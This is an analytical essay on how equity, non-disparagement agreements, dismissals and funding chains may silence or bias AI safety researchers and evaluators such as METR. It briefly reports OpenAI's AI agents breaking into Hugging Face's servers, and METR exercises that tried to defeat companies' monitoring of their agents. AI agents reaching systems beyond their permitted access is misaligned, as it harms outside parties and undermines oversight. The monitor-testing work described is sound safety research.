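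Beth Barnes, who leads METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, signed the release when she left OpenAI. She wrote that she had assumed it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that lawyers later told her it was probably unenforceable. She could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, but she thought the release probably had some effect because she wanted companies to see her as someone who keeps promises and can be trusted with confidential information.

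Barnes said that she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She put this down mostly to ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person saw inside a company, and to companies' informal power. A company that dislikes a critic can become less willing to collaborate, or make life harder for her friends on its staff. Researchers also want to look like neutral experts rather than campaigners.

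If Barnes is right, a researcher with no shares could be as quiet as one with very valuable shares. She had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, so she had little financial reason to play down the influence of equity when she wrote. But the auditing experiments found that people are poor judges of what influences them. Her case also shows that a conflict can be hard to get rid of, since OpenAI had refused to let her donate the equity or give it to a colleague, and she had to wait for a chance to sell.

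### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit contract. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he gave up equity to be free to criticise the company. The *New York Times* valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned.

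OpenAI's message of 23 May covered people who had refused to sign, so according to the company, Kokotajlo would keep his units. He could not have known this in April. If he expected to lose them all, he valued his freedom to speak at more than $1.7 million.

Signing reveals much less about an employee's views than refusing does. Someone who signs may have the same fears as a colleague who refuses, but have children to support, have nothing new to tell the public, or expect to do more good by staying on friendly terms with the company. Her signature shows only that she valued the right to criticise less than the money at risk, not that she had come to think AI was safe.

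Kokotajlo also described pressure on staff who were still at OpenAI. He told Fortune (2024) that those who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was fit to publish. Such pressure would keep researchers quiet even without an exit contract, so a lack of papers warning about these risks is weak evidence that an AI company's researchers have stopped worrying about them.

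### The right-to-warn letter and the law

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven, including Kokotajlo, came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo accuses OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI.

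The letter asked AI companies to give up any agreement that stops people from criticising them over risk, and not to punish critics by withholding equity they had earned. It also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. It argued that companies should tolerate open criticism and not retaliate against someone who discloses confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

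Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, even though the company had dropped its non-disparagement terms less than two weeks earlier. Those four clearly still held their beliefs but were afraid, or at least cautious, about voicing them under their own names. If they trusted OpenAI's promise, losing vested units could no longer be their main worry, but they could still lose their jobs and their unvested units.

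The letter pointed out that whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks broke no law. California has since closed part of this gap. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to deal with it. Developers also may not retaliate against employees for these reports, and the largest must provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, and it does not extend to talking to a newspaper or a non-profit.

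### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In mid-2024 a member of the AI safety movement wrote online, based on private information, that the company had offered at least one employee a large financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Several current and former staff replied that the company had never offered them such terms.

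Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed part of the story. Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements, which give departing staff extra money, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had begun removing the terms that June. He said that people who had signed were free to disclose that, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested shares.

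Ines would be no worse off than before if she refused a $50,000 severance deal, but refusing to sign papers like OpenAI's could lose her $600,000 that was already hers. People generally work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size, so OpenAI's terms would probably have silenced more people than a severance deal even if the sums had been equal. Under either arrangement, as long as the promise was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was satisfied or had a financial reason to keep quiet.

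### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, six months before the exit papers became public, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 95% of employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

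When Altman was dismissed, investors were preparing a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees who hoped to sell had good reason to want him back. Microsoft had publicly offered to match their pay, so their threat to move there does not show that they were indifferent to money.

Loyalty would explain the letter equally well. Many employees admired Altman or had joined because of him, and the board barely explained its decision. Fear for the company is just as plausible. Once hundreds of colleagues had threatened to leave, even a new recruit with no vested units could see that OpenAI might collapse, which would end her job and several years of research. An employee who cared only about safety might have signed because she thought a mass move to Microsoft would be worse than Altman's return.

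A researcher could try to separate these motives by comparing people with different amounts of equity to sell. If money mattered most, long-serving staff with many vested units should have signed more often than recent hires. But only about 40 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees did not sign, so a difference between the groups would be hard to detect. Colleagues could also see who signed, which made refusing awkward whatever a person thought.

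The individual cases are also mixed. According to Transformer, Kokotajlo, Leike, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe and the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner appear not to have signed the letter calling for Altman's return, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Kokotajlo had more than a million dollars at stake, so a large holding did not determine his choice. Sutskever voted to remove Altman but then signed the letter.

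The letter was about who should run the company, and both sides included people who expected a catastrophe, so none of this shows what the signers thought about the danger of AI.

### Stock options at companies accused of false accounting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked at many companies to see whether equity generally keeps employees quiet, which a single company in crisis cannot show. They focused on stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. False accounts that push up the share price make the options more valuable, but exposing the fraud may make them worthless. A company committing fraud could therefore give ordinary staff more options to discourage them from reporting it.

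Their sample consisted of 784 shareholder lawsuits over misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared the options these companies gave ordinary staff with the grants at similar companies that nobody had accused. Posner (2016) gives the averages:

| Companies and period | Options granted, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
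| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after exposure | 1.67% |
| Companies not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without one, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to AI companies. Grants were 78% larger where no employee blew the whistle than where one did (2.44% against 1.37%). The options that staff already held were also larger, at 6.14% of the company's stock against 3.47%. Both grant averages are below the 2.49% for all accused companies, so they must come from a somewhat different set of cases.

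The grants rise during the misreporting and fall afterwards, as they would if managers were buying silence. But most of the gap between accused and other companies predates the misreporting. It was 0.55 percentage points before and 0.87 during. Companies that pay generously in options may simply be more tempted to inflate their share price.

The sample also includes only companies that got caught, so it would leave out any company whose options kept every employee silent, as Morris (2017) points out in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*. Only about 10% of the companies had a whistleblower, so the 78% figure depends on fewer than a hundred companies.

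Sloan (2016), discussing the study by Call and colleagues, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects, and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues had conceded that they could not observe why any employee spoke up or kept quiet. By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) links large equity grants for ordinary staff to closer scrutiny of a company's financial reports by those who monitor them.

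An alternative explanation is that employees believe in their company. Earlier research suggests that companies tend to pay in options when employees are too optimistic about the company's value. These employees would accept more options and might also fail to suspect fraud. Their companies would then have large grants and few whistleblowers, as Call and colleagues found, even if no employee was withholding suspicions. Similarly, a safety researcher with a lot of equity in an AI company might raise no alarm because she trusts her employer.

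### Experiments on stock pay and willingness to report

*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a 2020 draft by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received stock options at work. Participants read about an imaginary division manager who was disguising expenses to make profits look higher. The department manager who discovered this received about 80% of his or her yearly pay in options. Participants rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, on a scale from 1 to 7.

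They averaged 5.69, and a comparison group of 216 salaried employees averaged 5.85. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan, because a difference of 0.16 could easily arise by chance. Given the spread of the answers, options could plausibly have lowered the average by as much as 0.45 points or raised it by as much as 0.13, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The comparison group was also poorly suited to the test because 57% of its members had held stock options at some point.

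Scheetz and colleagues also varied the terms of the options. Some participants read that the first quarter of their options would vest the next day, and others read that it would vest in four years. In half the cases the options were already worth money, because the fixed price was below the market price. Willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, when the options were valuable and about to vest. It was 5.80 when they were worthless and years from vesting, and roughly 5.4 in the other two conditions.

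The people with the most to lose immediately were the readiest to report, which is the opposite of what the idea of hush money predicts. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that they wanted to stop the fraud before it did more damage to the company. Plans to sell shares before reporting do not explain the result. Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell on discovering the fraud, although most knew that this was illegal insider trading. But those who would sell were neither more nor less likely to report.

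In another experiment, reported in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared stock that managers could sell at once with restricted stock, which they had to hold. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report wrongdoing if a large reward was on offer, but could discourage them if there was none. American law rewards people who report securities fraud with 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects, and by October 2016 the largest reward had exceeded $30 million. An employee who believes that a model is dangerous usually has no securities fraud to report, so she cannot expect this reward. If she also holds shares she cannot yet sell, her position is closer to the condition in which restricted stock could discourage reporting.

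These decisions were about hypothetical frauds, and the people making them risked nothing by saying they would speak up. Fraud is also illegal and can be proved from documents, whereas the danger of a new model is a matter of judgment.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers. While still employed, Tomek Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mikita Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Zvi quotes both posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, along with one by Jasmine Wang about a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. Wang and 1,385 others had signed it, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading AI companies.

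The three researchers later wrote that nearly 400 of the signers worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. These employees signed in July, two months before Altman and other chief executives came out in favour of a slowdown, so equity and the prospect of more had not silenced everyone. The roughly 90% of OpenAI staff who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the petition.

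ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides of the dispute that followed. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired the researchers for putting safety before its short-term interests.

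The quarrel grew out of an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. He reported that OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

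The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September a news site published design details of OpenAI's newest model. Investigators suspected that the information had passed through Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who was helping METR, and asked to see the three employees' messages to him. Some of the messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the app they used, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denied leaking anything. Wang said OpenAI had told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it. OpenAI replied that the access itself was not the problem.

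OpenAI also maintained that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but it did not give details, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more strictly because they were outspoken. To find out, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who handled information the same way. California's new law would probably not settle the matter, because it does not protect conversations with a non-profit such as METR.

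The dispute was about information, and neither side blamed equity, but dismissal can still cost an employee money. OpenAI's 2024 promise protects only vested units, so a dismissed employee in Ines's position would lose the other $360,000. Even if a company can no longer threaten vested equity, it can still dismiss employees before they earn more, without needing a secret contract.

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and not everyone at OpenAI was afraid. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2 October 2026) uses internal messages to describe how staff prevailed over one of the company's leaders. If Korbak is right, fewer people would put their names to a new petition for a slowdown than to July's, while support in an anonymous survey would hold steady.

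The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Until it does, a cautious employee has reason to avoid such groups altogether, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is true.

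## The dispute over conflicts of interest among researchers, evaluators and funders

Safety researchers who worry that owning shares in an AI company could compromise them can decline the shares, give them away, or keep and disclose them. Members of the AI safety movement disagree about which of these an employee owes the public. Since September 2026, outsiders have asked similar questions about the movement's charitable foundations and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

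### Whether safety staff should take equity

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked since 2019, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He thought a prudent civilisation would not accept any company's plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

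Carlsmith also accepted shares. A reader named Adam objected in the comments that someone who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose a huge sum if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He replied that the shares might bias his reading of the evidence or tempt him to act against his own conclusions. Clearer evidence about a model would reduce the bias but not the temptation.

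He weighed this against being able to donate the money, help his family, perhaps raise children, pay for his own projects and choose later jobs more freely. He admitted that not all of these reasons were altruistic. He planned to take the shares for now, keep his spending low enough that he could afford to lose them, and give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

A plan to reconsider later gets harder to carry out as shares vest. At $200 a share, Ines, the imaginary engineer, would give up $240,000 by renouncing her vested shares after a year and $600,000 after 30 months. By then the shares may also have affected her judgment about whether to keep them. She could avoid this by committing at the start to donate or sell them on fixed dates.

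An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion doubted that equity mattered much. They could not remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Other pressures seemed far stronger to them, such as friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being around people who know what is going on. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical.

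If the employee is right, refusing shares would remove only a small part of the pressure, because a researcher paid in cash would still have friends and a job to lose. But outsiders could at least check whether a researcher had refused shares, which they can't do for the influence of friendships.

Refusing equity could also make a researcher less persuasive to some audiences. Inside a company, colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who would lose money if they acted on it. But outside, as one commenter noted, many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. They may take a shareholder's warning as advertising.

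An AI company could pay all its staff in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash, with their total pay worth the same as everyone else's. It could also pay safety staff less, or the movement could press them to turn down most of their pay. Carlsmith pointed out that lower pay would make safety work less attractive than work on more powerful models, especially to strong researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money.

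Paying cash of equal value avoids that problem, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as equal. If Ines's shares were worth $50 each when she joined, the cash equivalent of her grant would have been $240,000 over four years. The shares are now worth $960,000, so she would have missed $720,000 of growth that her colleagues received. The company could promise to make up the difference, but then her pay would depend on the share price again.

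Large pay cuts would also change who applies. They would deter people with little commitment, as the burdens of a strict church do. But they would also deter committed people with debts or children, leaving more of the work to people who are already rich.

### Money refused and money kept

A contributor to the forum LessWrong turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. The contributor did not want to add to the risk of extinction or signal that founding another AI company was a good idea. Anthropic had invited several people from the safety community, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. They would have had no votes, because a manager would have voted their shares.

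At the offer price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about 1,500 times as much as in that round. Ignoring dilution, an investment of $10,000 would have grown to $15 million. But the contributor had turned down a small stake in a new company and could not have known that it would become a fortune, so the decision is evidence of conviction only to the extent that they expected it to cost them money.

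Another reader asked for proof that the motive was fear of AI and not doubt about the investment. The earliest public explanation the contributor could find was from 2023. The refusal had rested partly on a private document by Dario Amodei, which had seemed impolite to discuss in public. This is believable, but a statement made at the time would have been much better evidence.

A third commenter thought the refusal was pointless because other investors would have supplied the money. They recommended investing and then criticising the company openly. The reply was that early money and endorsements had mattered a lot, because many of Anthropic's first employees joined a company that safety people seemed to approve of. An investor who criticised Anthropic might also lose the chance to invest again, and would lose money by campaigning for laws that reduced the company's value.

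Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. But he kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI, his previous employer. When the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why during an event at Stanford, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", NDTV reports. He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. He has not disclosed how much he holds.

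Coxon's decision to give up the Anthropic grant is good evidence that he wanted to leave more than he wanted the shares, but it does not show that his forecast is correct. People can be right or wrong about AI whether they are sincere or like money.

The OpenAI shares Coxon kept damage his credibility less than they first seem to. He accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence, and a law that slowed them down could reduce the value of those shares, so he is speaking against his own financial interest. The shares would be more of a problem if he had criticised only Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

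Wilcox (2026) gives another reason to doubt him in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column hostile to Anthropic. Wilcox objects that the warning looked spontaneous although a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. But hiring a publicist is consistent with sincerity, because someone who believed AI could kill everyone would want as many people as possible to hear about it.

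Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, told the Stanford audience that he was unsure whether he had been right to leave and that he might return to an AI company. Carlsmith joined Anthropic, though he and Coxon both think AI could be catastrophic. They differ mainly over where a worried person can do the most good. Counting how many safety researchers take or quit well-paid jobs would therefore reveal little about how dangerous they think AI is.

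### The alleged chain from Anthropic's shares to METR

On 14 September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of being "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass (2026) argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares enrich his foundation, Good Ventures, whose money reaches METR through other organisations. He concluded that METR could not risk harming Anthropic. He added that the same fortune pays for journalism that frightens the public about AI and so creates demand for evaluators. He called for Congress to investigate.

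The post drew nearly 5 million views within days, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which compared the post's claims with public records but did not vouch for them. Parts of the chain are well documented, but not the part that reaches METR.

Moskovitz confirmed the first part of this, replying that his and his wife's Anthropic shares were entirely in "our foundation" and brought them no personal benefit. He did not name the foundation in that reply. The latest available tax filing from Good Ventures does not show whether Good Ventures holds the shares, because it groups private investments under general headings. *Forbes* estimated that the couple had donated at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Bass uses that figure, which is therefore an upper limit.

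Bass also claims that these shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. Suppose that it included the Anthropic stake at $500 million, roughly what 0.8% of the company was worth in early 2025, and that nothing else has changed in value. Then:

Anthropic's share of the portfolio = 7.7 / (10.1 − 0.5 + 7.7) ≈ 45%

The Anthropic stake is a little under half of Good Ventures' assets, or less if the stake is smaller than 0.8%. That is still a very large bet on one company. But if Anthropic failed, Good Ventures would keep about $9.6 billion, so its grantees would not necessarily collapse too, although Bass predicts they would.

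Moskovitz's reply addresses personal greed, which is only part of the suspicion. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe has reason to want his foundation to grow richer, even if he cannot spend any of the money on himself.

The next link is from Good Ventures to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. The two are legally separate, but Moskovitz is still Coefficient's biggest funder. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in the last few years, but that money was for global health.

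The funding chain is weakest at METR, which does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient among the many supporters named on its website. Those it does name include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people who work at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes how that grant would pay for tests of whether AI systems can act on their own.

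METR's list of funders is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people, so Good Ventures' money could reach METR through one of them. METR also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. If he still holds the shares, METR has a supporter with a stake in Anthropic, which is a more direct link than the possible one through Good Ventures.

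Even an unbroken chain would not prove dependence, because each step dilutes the connection. The part of METR's income that rests on Anthropic shares through Good Ventures would be:

exposure = a × b × c

METR's exposure to Anthropic shares through pooled funds can be estimated by multiplying three fractions: the fraction of METR's income that comes from the funds, the fraction of the funds' money that comes from Good Ventures, and the fraction of Good Ventures' wealth that is in Anthropic shares. If these were 20%, 25% and 45%, the exposure would be about 2%. If all three were 80%, it would be about 51%. METR names its donors but doesn't give amounts, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

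METR is not short of money. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Protos doubled this to get $142 million a year, but that may be too high, because donors may have promised the money over several years and METR may raise less in the next six months.

### Free access and the content of METR's reports

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and, according to its conflict policy, none has ever paid it for an assessment that identifies the company. Bass's remark about the payroll is therefore wrong if taken literally. But METR uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models and needs their permission to see anything they do not release. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to give it eight weeks of access to employees and internal transcripts. Amodei urged other companies to accept similar "embedded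 evaluators".

This dependence is more direct than any in Bass's account. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, even if its donors care little about Anthropic's share price. An outside contractor with access to Anthropic's internal models discussed the problem with a critic on a forum. The contractor argued that having no shares and no job at the company made a substantial difference. The critic thought that most of the conflict remained when a big company granted access to a small organisation or an individual, but doubted that they could settle the matter, since it rested mostly on intuition.

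Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR issued five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind one of these reports in October but agreed that the risk was low. Bass would expect that verdict from a captured evaluator, but an independent evaluator would also reach it if the risk really was low.

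Comparing how evaluators treat different companies would be more informative. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient helped to start Redwood and still finances it. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts that support at $36m. Moskovitz's foundation owns shares in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so the donor's financial interest here favoured a severe report. If donors' shares influence evaluators, METR and Redwood should be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI.

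In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR and Redwood published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. An expert with no ties to Anthropic or OpenAI could grade the two sets of findings with the names removed, then check whether the published summaries treated equally serious faults alike.

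Bass's claim about journalism has firmer support. Coefficient's records show two grants totaling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says it does not let donors control its reporting. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose article on Anthropic employees' giving disclosed several of these ties and reported criticism of the donors. That article is hard to explain as publicity for Anthropic, though one article does not prove independence.

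Bass's theory is nearly the reverse of the suspicion that money has softened the movement. He believes that money makes the movement louder and more frightening, and that its members go easy only on Anthropic. These claims are compatible, but together they make his theory hard to refute. Unless he says in advance what an honest evaluator would publish, an alarming report would count as fearmongering and a reassuring one as a favour to Anthropic.

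### Holden Karnofsky and donations from Anthropic staff

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, so he links the funders to the company more closely than Moskovitz does. When Berger defended Coefficient's independence, a critic brought up the marriage and argued that any Coefficient board member who gave heavily to METR would have an obvious conflict. Protos names no board member who has done so.

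Karnofsky had himself raised a related problem months before Bass did. In February 2026 he led a revision of Anthropic's safety policy that recommends outside review of companies' claims about risk. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky pointed out that many of the company's employees have friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

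A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares and has never received a donation from the company's staff may still hope for one. Counting that hope as a financial interest might disqualify most of the non-profits that know enough to do the work.

METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for funds, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from such employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also explained that METR competes with AI companies for staff and finds it hard to match their pay. The ban therefore denies METR money it could use well from a very rich group of sympathetic donors.

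The ban may not stop money that arrives indirectly. Transformer expects Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, which advise wealthy donors, to attract gifts from Anthropic employees, and both already support METR. If an employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers then choose on their own to fund METR, the employee has not directed the gift. METR could close this gap by accepting grants only from funds that keep AI employees' money in a separate account, though some funds might find that too much trouble.

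### How donors could shape the field without corruption

Critics of AI companies could receive less funding even if every donor and grantee were honest and nobody asked for a favourable report. Some people who feared AI became rich by working at AI companies, and they now support organisations that they, their colleagues and their advisers respect. Anthropic employees will often believe that tests and technical research are useful, and may doubt that a campaign to stop the company would be. Organisations notice which projects win grants and propose similar ones.

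Suppose that donors outside the industry give $100 million a year, half to evaluators and half to campaigners who want AI development to stop. Anthropic employees then add $400 million, a tenth to the campaigners and the rest to the evaluators. The campaigners' budget rises from $50 million to $90 million, but their share of the field's money falls from 50% to 18% because the evaluators now have $410 million. The campaigners will find it harder to hire, and a newcomer to the field will mostly meet evaluators.

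This can happen only if the donors mostly agree. Anthropic has thousands of employees, some of whom criticise its policies, and people who work for drug companies give to charities that criticise the industry. The donors need not be unanimous, however, because shared work, friends and advisers might be enough to skew their total giving.

The tilt might also come from who chooses to work at Anthropic rather than from their shares. Somebody who thinks the company should shut down is unlikely to apply, so its staff may have preferred evaluators to campaigners before they owned any equity. In that case, paying them in cash would leave their donations much the same.

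Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. Coefficient could also have refused because it thought that protests were ineffective or that this group was badly run. One way to tell is to ask foundations that have no AI shares. If they turned PauseAI US down about as often, Coefficient's link to Anthropic would not be needed to explain its decision.

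In early 2026 a member of the effective altruism movement published predictions of what would happen within five years if these concerns were justified. Money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits. Groups that had called for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the field as a whole. METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial money from governments or other donors outside the industry.

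The prediction about binding limits is the most useful. But groups seeking such limits might also grow slowly because donors of every kind dislike confrontation, so testing the prediction requires a comparison with donors who have no AI wealth. A large share of money from Anthropic would show that capture was possible, but not that it had happened. The prediction about METR is almost impossible to disprove, because METR already has donors outside the industry and its success would count as an exception that the prediction allows.

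The same critic said the concern would be proved wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety organisations produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. The second condition is demanding, since a legislature might ignore an excellent report for reasons unrelated to its funding.

Other sources of money are growing. Britain's AI Security Institute supports METR and runs its own tests, and the European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical advice. Foundations with no particular link to effective altruism have entered the field. Money from OpenAI's foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could offset any favouritism towards Anthropic, but not any preference that shareholders in both companies might have for laws that don't restrict AI development.

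These sources may still be small compared with the new fortunes from AI companies' shares. Another forum commenter argued that even hoping for this money gives effective altruism a conflict of interest. The movement might criticise Anthropic too gently and OpenAI too harshly, and politicians would have reason to ask it for proof that its proposals were impartial, which is hard to give in a technical field.

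### What the remedies would cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more to the research group, with its date and amount, and Coefficient's donations for 2026 add up to about $26 million. If METR and the pooled funds that support it published the same details, outsiders could replace the guesses in the exposure formula with real numbers. Some donors would lose their privacy and might give less. In laboratory experiments, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest discounted the advice too little, so disclosure would help auditors and journalists more than ordinary readers.

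Foundations also use disclosure internally. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then have them tell whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. Staff must report a bottle of wine worth more than $50 from a grantee if they cannot politely refuse it. But these rules cover the interests of staff, and a whole foundation cannot withdraw from decisions that affect the interests of its largest donor.

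Strict rules on recusal, or withdrawing from a decision, would also exclude the people best able to judge a grant application, because most experts in the field know one another. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the grantmaker Long Term Future Fund, proposed that few conflicts should block a grant or require a fund member to withdraw entirely. In return, the fund would be very open about its conflicts. A romantic relationship with an applicant, current or ended within the past year, would still have required recusal. METR's staff could hardly withdraw from assessing Anthropic, because assessing AI companies is their job.

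Selling the shares would do more. If Moskovitz's foundation sold its Anthropic stake and bought a broad range of other investments, the chain that Bass describes could not start. A foundation that sold in early 2025 for $500 million would have missed up to $7.2 billion of growth by May 2026, much of which could have gone to global health. A sale now would give up only future gains, which are uncertain, and would protect grantees if the price crashed. Now that Anthropic is listed, selling as soon as the lock-up allows looks like the remedy with the most benefit for its cost.

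Employees cannot divest so easily. Ines can sell vested shares when her company's rules permit, but her unvested shares still tie her to the company. She could promise to donate them, although Anthropic staff who have pledged shares say that money for causes they care about also biases them.

A blind trust hands a person's investments to an independent manager, who trades them without telling the owner. It suits a politician with a varied portfolio, who soon loses track of what the manager holds. An employee who put only Anthropic shares in a blind trust would know what it contained until the manager sold them. She could just as well sell the shares herself, unless she wanted the manager to choose the date to avoid accusations of insider trading.

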